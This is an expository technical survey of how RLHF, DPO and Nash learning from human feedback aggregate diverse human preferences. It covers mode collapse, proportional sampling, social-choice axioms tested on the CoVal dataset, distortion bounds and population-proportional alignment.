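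*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability under the policy, so that rarer outcomes have their rewards scaled up more. If A and B have rewards of 4 and 1, an 80/20 policy is in balance because both divided rewards equal 5 (4/0.8 and 1/0.2). A KL penalty is then not needed to prevent collapse, and only moves the policy from these shares towards the reference policy's. However, the rewards have to be on the right scale. With the Bradley–Terry rewards of 1.39 and 0, B's divided reward would always be 0 and B would disappear, so a developer would first have to convert each reward *r* to *e^r*. The method must also treat the divided reward as a fixed number during each update. Otherwise its average is the sum of all the rewards, which is the same for every policy that gives each outcome some probability.

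*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li et al., 2026) approximates forward KL within small groups of sampled replies. It computes a target share for each reply from its reward, then adds the squared difference between that target and the policy's share to the ordinary training loss. On hard optimisation problems such as route planning, solution quality rose from 40.1% to 43.9% of a near-optimal benchmark, and mathematics scores rose by 2.0%.

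This has two weaknesses as a way to match opinion. First, it doesn't protect replies that never appear in a sample. Second, it computes the policy's shares from the average log-probability per token. This avoids penalising long replies, but it means that matching the shares doesn't match the probabilities of the replies themselves. If replies A and B are both 100 tokens long and their computed shares are 80% and 20%, their average log-probabilities differ by 1.39 per token, so the policy is 4¹⁰⁰ times as likely to write A as B.

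A third approach changes the training pairs. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) samples a pool of replies and scores them with a reward model. It pairs the most unusual of the good replies, as preferred, with the most common of the bad replies, as rejected, then applies DPO as usual. The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, named more than 10% of its invented characters Astrid. Training on the new pairs made characters' attributes up to 45.6% more diverse than ordinary DPO did, with no loss of quality. The method aims to make all good replies about equally probable. This suits invented names, but it would make a view held by 5% of people about as probable as one held by 60%.

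*PolyAlign* (2026) adds a term to DPO that favours replies close to what people write, as scored by a separate critic model. The paper proves that when the critic scores the preferred reply as more human-like than the rejected one, the new term pushes the policy in the same direction as the DPO loss. The term then widens the gap in favour of the preferred reply, whereas representing a minority who prefer the other reply would require narrowing it.

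### Would a user want a random answer?

For Slocum and colleagues' survey question about income inequality, a proportional policy picks one of the four answers at random for each user, with a 55% chance of the leading one. Two people who ask the same question would get different answers 62.5% of the time, and neither would learn that opinion is divided. A user who wants to know what people think would learn more from a reply that describes all four views and how common each is. A user who wants advice has little reason to want a randomly chosen answer. The policy also reproduces the raters' mistakes. If everyone prefers A but answers at random 10% of the time, the rate Christiano and colleagues assumed, the data show a 95/5 split and one user in 20 gets the reply that nobody wants.

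The case for proportional sampling is stronger for a system that answers the same question millions of times. Slocum and colleagues worry mainly that if a million people ask about inequality and all get the most popular answer, the system may strengthen a view that little more than half the population holds. Always choosing the most popular answer is also unstable. If support for one of two answers drops from 51% to 49%, every response changes, whereas only 2% change under proportional sampling.

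Some users need the whole distribution of opinion. Xiao and colleagues imagine a restaurant chain deciding between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. If the chain asks a model to play 100 customers, it wants to know how they split between the dishes. A model trained at β = 0.1 with an even reference policy could give a split of 98 to 2 when the true split is 60 to 40. The distribution also matters for simulated surveys and synthetic training data, and to a lesser extent for stories, where doctors should not all have the same name.

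Proportional sampling therefore makes most sense when someone looks at many outputs together, or when the system's combined effect on public opinion matters more than any single reply. For one person with one question, finding out what that person wants is usually better. If 20% of grieving users want a religious reply, a proportional policy gives each grieving user a religious reply 20% of the time, whether or not that user wants one. A model that asked first could give nearly all of them the reply they wanted.

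## Regularised training as a voting rule

Proportional representation is one property a developer might want when turning people's rankings into a policy. Another is that a reply should not become rarer because a rater has come to like it more. Social choice theorists, who study collective decisions mathematically, call such requirements axioms and use them to compare voting rules. An ordinary voting rule takes only the voters' rankings as input, but training with a KL penalty also depends on the reference policy. In *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) therefore study rules that take both inputs and return a probability for each reply.

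They treat every reply as a separate option. In a real model, training on one reply also changes the probabilities of similar ones. Leaving this out isolates the faults that come from how a method combines judgements.

### DPO and NLHF as rules

For DPO, the voting rule is the ideal policy derived earlier. It multiplies each reply's probability under the reference policy by *e*^(*r*/β), where *r* is the reply's best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward. These rewards are finite only if a chain of individual preferences leads from every reply to every other. This condition holds for 1,320 of the 1,399 sets of rankings in CoVal, an OpenAI dataset in which people rank four replies to the same prompt.

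Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) uses no rewards. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) sets up a game between two policies, π and π′, in which the score of π is

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the probability that a random rater prefers a reply drawn from π to one drawn from π′. The remaining terms penalise each policy for moving away from the reference policy. Papers on NLHF usually write τ for β. As in RLHF, the penalty keeps the policy close to replies on which the preference model is likely to be accurate.

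The game has exactly one equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its policy, and both sides use the same policy there. That policy satisfies

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{m_y(\pi)}{2\beta}\right)$$

where *m_y*(π) is the margin of reply *y* against the policy's own replies: the share of raters who prefer *y* to a reply drawn from π, minus the share who prefer the drawn reply. The policy appears on both sides of the equation, so the support that a reply gets depends on what else the policy produces. Without the penalty, the solution is a maximal lottery, also called a von Neumann winner, which is a way of choosing replies at random that no other way beats on average.

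With two replies, the margin is 2*p* − 1 for any policy, and NLHF multiplies the reference odds by exp((2*p* − 1)/(2β)). For an 80/20 split and an even reference policy, A's share is 69% at β = 0.375, 92% at β = 0.125 and almost 100% at β = 0.008. On close splits, NLHF sharpens opinion about as much as DPO does with a β four times as large. It sharpens lopsided splits less than DPO does at that β, because the margin cannot exceed 1, while the reward gap has no limit.

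### Moving a reply up can make it rarer

A rule is monotonic if moving a reply up in a rater's ranking, with everything else unchanged, never lowers that reply's probability. DPO is monotonic at every β. Holliday and colleagues prove that NLHF is monotonic only if β is at least 3/8, or at least 1/8 if every rater ranks all the replies. Below those values, there is some combination of rankings and reference policy for which moving a reply up lowers its probability.

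Suppose 40 raters rank three replies A, B, C, 25 rank them B, C, A, 20 rank them C, A, B, and 15 rank them C, B, A. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Without a KL penalty, NLHF gives A 43% of the time. If the last 15 raters move A above B, A's share falls to 30%. This happens because the change weakens B, the only reply that beats C, so C rises from 29% to 50%, and C beats A. With a KL penalty of weight β = 1/8 and a reference policy that gives each reply equal probability, the same change raises A's share from 35% to 41%.

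Munos and colleagues tried values of β from 0.005 to 0.02 and reported results for 0.008, far below either threshold. On one CoVal prompt, with β = 0.01 and an even reference policy, a reply's probability falls from 73% to 53% when a single rater moves it up.

A developer could restore monotonicity by raising β, but the preference data would then have little effect on a language model. At β = 1/8, the NLHF formula can change the odds between two replies by a factor of at most *e*⁸, or about 3,000. The reference probabilities of complete replies to a CoVal prompt often differ by factors of a billion or more, so in most cases the reference policy would determine which of two replies is more likely.

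### Adding a rater who likes the reply

Positive involvement requires that a reply's probability not fall when a new rater joins and ranks it first. Negative involvement requires that a reply's probability not rise when a new rater joins and ranks it last. DPO and NLHF violate both axioms, whatever the value of β.

The result for DPO is surprising because a Bradley–Terry model ranks replies by Borda score, and under the Borda rule a new voter can't lower a reply's rank by placing it first or raise it by placing it last. On one CoVal prompt, with β = 0.1 and the language model Mistral-Nemo as the reference policy, adding a rater who ranks a reply first cuts its probability from 87% to 27%. On another, with Qwen2.5 as the reference policy, adding a rater who ranks a reply last raises its probability from 7% to over 99%.

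In one small example, five raters rank three replies in the order A, C, B, four rank them C, A, B, and one ranks them B, A, C. The best-fitting rewards put A ahead of B by 2.38. When an eleventh rater ranks them A, B, C, A's lead over B shrinks to 2.18. Nine of the first ten raters already preferred A to B, so one more adds little to A's lead. But the new rater is only the second to prefer B to C, and that raises B's reward more than A's.

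At β = 0.1, this drop of 0.2 divides the odds of A over B by about 7. If the reference policy strongly favours B and gives A and C the same tiny probability, A's share could fall from 73% to 29%.

Holliday and colleagues compare both methods with proportional Borda, which multiplies each reply's reference probability by *e*^(η*B*), where *B* is the reply's total Borda score and η is a constant. A new rater who ranks A first adds more points to A than to any other reply, so A's probability cannot fall. The rule is also monotonic. A developer could implement it by changing the targets in IPO, a relative of DPO that fits the policy's log-odds by least squares.

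Proportional Borda disadvantages minorities, though, because it adds up points instead of averaging them. With two replies and an even reference policy, an 80/20 split gives odds of *e*^(60η) in favour of the majority's reply with 100 raters, and *e*^(600η) with 1,000. More data therefore makes the minority's reply rarer, as in the error model of disagreement. Ordinary IPO avoids this by dividing by the number of raters, but it can then violate positive involvement. For example, if everyone has ranked A first and B last, a new rater who ranks A first and B second lowers A's average lead over B.

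### The order of the data

Developers often train a model in several stages, using the result of one stage as the reference policy for the next. A rule is commutative if training on two sets of rankings, one after the other, gives the same final policy in either order. Bayesian updating has this property, since the order in which a prior is multiplied by two likelihoods doesn't change the posterior.

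The order of the training stages doesn't affect the result in DPO either, because each stage multiplies the policy by a factor that depends only on that stage's rankings. This fits the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty. In NLHF, the order can matter when there are more than two replies, because the factor also depends on the policy. On one CoVal prompt, Holliday and colleagues split the raters into two groups and applied NLHF with β = 0.01 to each in turn. One order gave nearly all the probability to the fourth reply, and the other gave it to the second.

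Even with DPO, training in stages gives a different result from pooling the data. Suppose two batches of comparisons each favour one response over another 80/20, the first reference policy gives both responses equal probability, and β = 1. Pooling the batches gives odds of 4 to 1, but training on one and then using the result as the reference policy for the other gives 4 × 4, or 16 to 1. Ten such rounds at β = 1 on the same data have the same ideal result as one round at β = 0.1. A developer who keeps updating the reference policy therefore increases the majority's lead at every stage, even if the penalty looks strong each time.

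Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, studies a moving reference policy in a group of agents that train on different preference data and observe one another's policies. Each agent has a reference policy and a "challenger", the policy whose replies it compares with its own. Either policy can stay fixed or follow the current policies of the agents that agent observes. If only the challengers move, the agents generally settle on different policies. If the reference policies move too, the group follows a common rule.

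That rule depends on the challenger. In one example, an agent with a quarter of the influence prefers the first reply to the second by a reward gap of 6. Two agents who share the other three quarters each prefer the second by 1. With a fixed challenger, reward gaps count in full. The weighted gap is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 in favour of the first reply and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 in favour of the second, so the first wins.

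With a moving challenger, only the chance of winning a comparison counts. The first agent adds at most 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, because a certain win is 0.5 above an even chance. The others prefer the second reply with probability 0.73, which adds 0.75 × (0.73 − 0.5) = 0.17, so the second reply wins. This version limits the influence of extreme preferences but also ignores how much a reply matters to the people who want it.

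### Tests on CoVal and on trained models

CoVal has about 17 raters per prompt, so one person can sometimes change the result. Holliday and colleagues call a set of rankings sensitive if changing or removing one rater's ranking moves a reply's probability by at least one percentage point. Between 13 and 332 of the 1,399 sets were sensitive, depending on the method, the reference policy and β. The researchers then counted violations of at least one percentage point:

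| Method | Axiom | β | How often the method violates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLHF | Monotonicity | 0.01 | About 5% of sensitive sets |
| NLHF | Monotonicity | 0.1 | None |
| NLHF | Involvement | Various | Up to about 18% of sensitive sets |
| DPO | Involvement | 0.1 | About 14–20% of sensitive sets |
| DPO | Involvement | 0.5 | Up to about 22% of sensitive sets |
| NLHF | Commutativity | 0.01 | At least 18–21% of all sets |

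Violations of the first two axioms are uncommon overall, since even 22% of 332 sets is only about 5% of the dataset. When they occur, the median change is mostly between 5 and 10 percentage points. Dependence on order is more common and more serious. In the affected sets, reversing the order typically shifts at least 35% of the total probability between replies. The researchers checked only some ways of splitting the raters into two groups, so the true frequency could be higher.

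DPO's violations come largely from lopsided reference policies and were negligible with an even one. The reference policies in these tests may be too lopsided, because they use the probability of each reply's exact wording instead of the total probability of all similar replies. With flatter reference policies, every type of violation still occurred, though some were smaller.

They then trained Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral-Nemo on CoVal rankings. DPO's results closely matched the formula and reproduced nearly all the predicted violations of involvement. For NLHF, they used the Nash-MD algorithm, and the results matched well apart from some extreme cases. In some of these, the formula gave nearly all the probability to a popular reply that the original model almost never wrote, but training raised the probability of a different reply that the original model wrote more often. Violations of monotonicity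 and involvement were again infrequent and generally small, but the order of the data often made a large difference.

### Does the penalty improve the rule?

*Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* (ICML 2026) is more favourable to NLHF. It proves that regularisation improves the axiomatic properties of the von Neumann winner, whereas the Borda rule still violates key axioms when regularised. The paper therefore recommends methods based on the von Neumann winner over standard RLHF.

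The monotonicity result agrees with the first half of this, since a strong enough penalty makes the rule satisfy an axiom that maximal lotteries violate. Without the penalty, NLHF switches from always giving B to always giving A when support for A passes 50%. The penalty makes A's share rise continuously instead, although at β = 0.008 with an even reference policy, 51% support already gives A a 78% share.

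The recommendation need not conflict with the finding that DPO is monotonic and commutative at every β while NLHF is not, because the Borda rule's best-known weaknesses concern other axioms. A Condorcet winner is a reply that a majority prefers to each alternative, and *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) notes that Borda scores need not select it. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) list Condorcet consistency among the axioms that RLHF violates, but argue that RLHF can still perform well under mild assumptions.

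In an earlier example, 60% of raters ranked three replies A, B, C and 40% ranked them B, C, A. A is the Condorcet winner, but B has the highest Borda score. With an even reference policy, the methods give these shares:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 4% | 96% | 0% |
| NLHF, β = 0.1 | 64% | 31% | 5% |
| First choices of the population | 60% | 40% | 0% |

DPO makes A much rarer than it was under the reference policy, which gave it a third of the time. NLHF never makes a Condorcet winner rarer. At the equilibrium, the policy's average margin against itself is zero, so any reply with a positive average margin against the policy becomes at least as probable as it was under the reference policy. However, a Condorcet winner will remain rare if the reference policy almost never gives it and β is large.

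Borda scores also depend on how many near-copies of a reply are in the data. In the example, B beats C every time and A beats C 60% of the time, so adding more versions of C increases B's lead over A. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk with language models, which produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

Neither method satisfies every axiom. NLHF seems the better choice for a developer who cares most about majority winners, while DPO is more predictable when training happens in stages. Holliday and colleagues reject neither method, and they doubt that the axioms usually cited for maximal lotteries are more compelling than monotonicity.

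### Average welfare near the reference policy

Another way to compare the methods is by how satisfied people are with the replies. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this with distortion, the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve divided by the average utility that the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means the method achieves half the average utility that was possible.

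If policies must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy, the worst-case distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with how consistently people choose the option they value more. DPO has the same distortion. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) explains that the distortion of NLHF grows only linearly. Halpern and colleagues describe NLHF's guarantee as optimal. If a KL penalty replaces the fixed limit, the guarantee still holds relative to policies equally far from the reference.

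The two methods differ because they compare replies with different alternatives. Suppose that in the 60/40 example the reference policy gives A and B half the time each and almost never gives C. At β = 0.1, NLHF gives A 73% of the time, because C hardly ever appears as an opponent. DPO still gives A only 4% of the time, because B's wins over C are in the training data. This mismatch is larger in the worst cases for RLHF, where raters mostly compare replies that the policy could hardly ever give.

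*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* suggests that the Borda rule will probably do better when the compared responses resemble the reference policy's outputs. Developers can arrange this by having raters compare samples from that policy. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analyse RLHF with rewards clipped at a maximum and conclude that RLHF is "a decent utilitarian aligner". The exponential result therefore shows that RLHF can perform badly on unfavourable data, not that it usually does.

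Low distortion also does little to protect a minority. If everyone in the 80/20 example values their preferred reply equally, always giving A produces the highest possible average utility, even though the 20% never get the reply they prefer.

### Population-proportional alignment

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) focus on that minority and propose two axioms. The first, population-proportional alignment, requires that a reply's probability under the policy, divided by the share of people who rank it first, not fall below some positive minimum. A minimum of 1 means exact proportionality.

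The second, population-bounded manipulability, limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. The maximum probability of the group's favourite reply rises with the group's true size and reaches 100% only if the group is the whole population. Under the strictest version, a group of 20% cannot get its favourite more than 20% of the time. The Borda rule has no such limit, as the example of A's supporters ranking B last showed.

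Kim and colleagues compare four rules, without a KL penalty. Pareto efficiency here means favouring one reply over another if everyone prefers it.

| Rule | Monotonic | Pareto efficient | Proportional | Limits manipulation | Needs only pairwise shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda rule (RLHF) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Maximal lotteries (NLHF) | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Random dictatorship | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
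| Kim and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The "No" entries for proportionality hold only without the penalty. The penalty leaves every reply some probability, so even standard DPO meets the weakest form of the first axiom. But in the 80/20 example at β = 0.1, B's probability divided by its share of first choices is only about five in a million. The size of the minimum ratio matters more than whether a rule satisfies the axiom.

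Random dictatorship picks a person at random and gives that person's favourite reply, so each reply's probability equals the proportion of people who rank it first. But pairwise shares alone do not determine that proportion. For example, suppose that in one population half the people rank three replies A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, while in a second population all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair splits 50/50 in both populations, but B is nobody's favourite in the first and the favourite of a third of people in the second.

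Kim and colleagues therefore work out which first-choice shares are compatible with the comparisons, then construct a policy close to that set. Their description of the set implies that an option's share of first choices cannot exceed its lowest pairwise share, because everyone who ranks it first also prefers it to each alternative. In the 60/40 example, the limits for A, B and C are 60%, 40% and 0%. These add up to 100%, so they must be the actual shares.

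In the example where every pair splits 50/50, each reply has a limit of 50%. A policy that divides probability in proportion to these limits would give each reply a third. If the population is the two opposing halves, A and C each get two-thirds of their proportional share, and B gets a third although nobody ranks it first. Asking each rater for a favourite, or recording which judgements came from the same person, would remove this uncertainty.

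Proportionality in this sense ignores everything below a person's first choice. Suppose 80 secular people rank reply A first, 20 religious people rank reply B first, and everybody ranks reply C, a general expression of sympathy, second. Random dictatorship would never choose C, even though C may be the best reply when the system cannot tell who is asking. Kim and colleagues also offer an adjustable version that can move from proportional shares towards the Condorcet winner, but the Condorcet winner here is A. They tested their framework on recommendation tasks and language models.

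### When the reward model is too simple

The table's claim that the Borda rule is Pareto efficient assumes that training can set each reply's reward independently. Real reward models calculate rewards from a shared internal representation. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that this can lead a reward model to rank reply B above reply A even when every rater prefers A, a failure that ordinary voting analysis would not predict.

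In their setting, each reply is a point in space, and each voter prefers replies that lie further in some direction. A voter can be a person or a written principle such as harmlessness. Suppose replies A and B are close together and everyone slightly prefers A, while voters disagree strongly about replies that are far apart. The training loss depends mostly on the distant pairs, so a reward function with limited flexibility will mainly fit those. It may rank B above A because that mistake adds almost nothing to the loss.

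More flexible reward models do not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it can occur with polynomials of any fixed degree, and with simple neural networks of any fixed width if their parameters are bounded. They also prove that it cannot occur with linear rewards in an idealised dataset where the compared replies differ equally in every direction and are all the same distance apart. A developer may therefore be able to reduce such errors by choosing more carefully which replies raters compare, without changing the training method.
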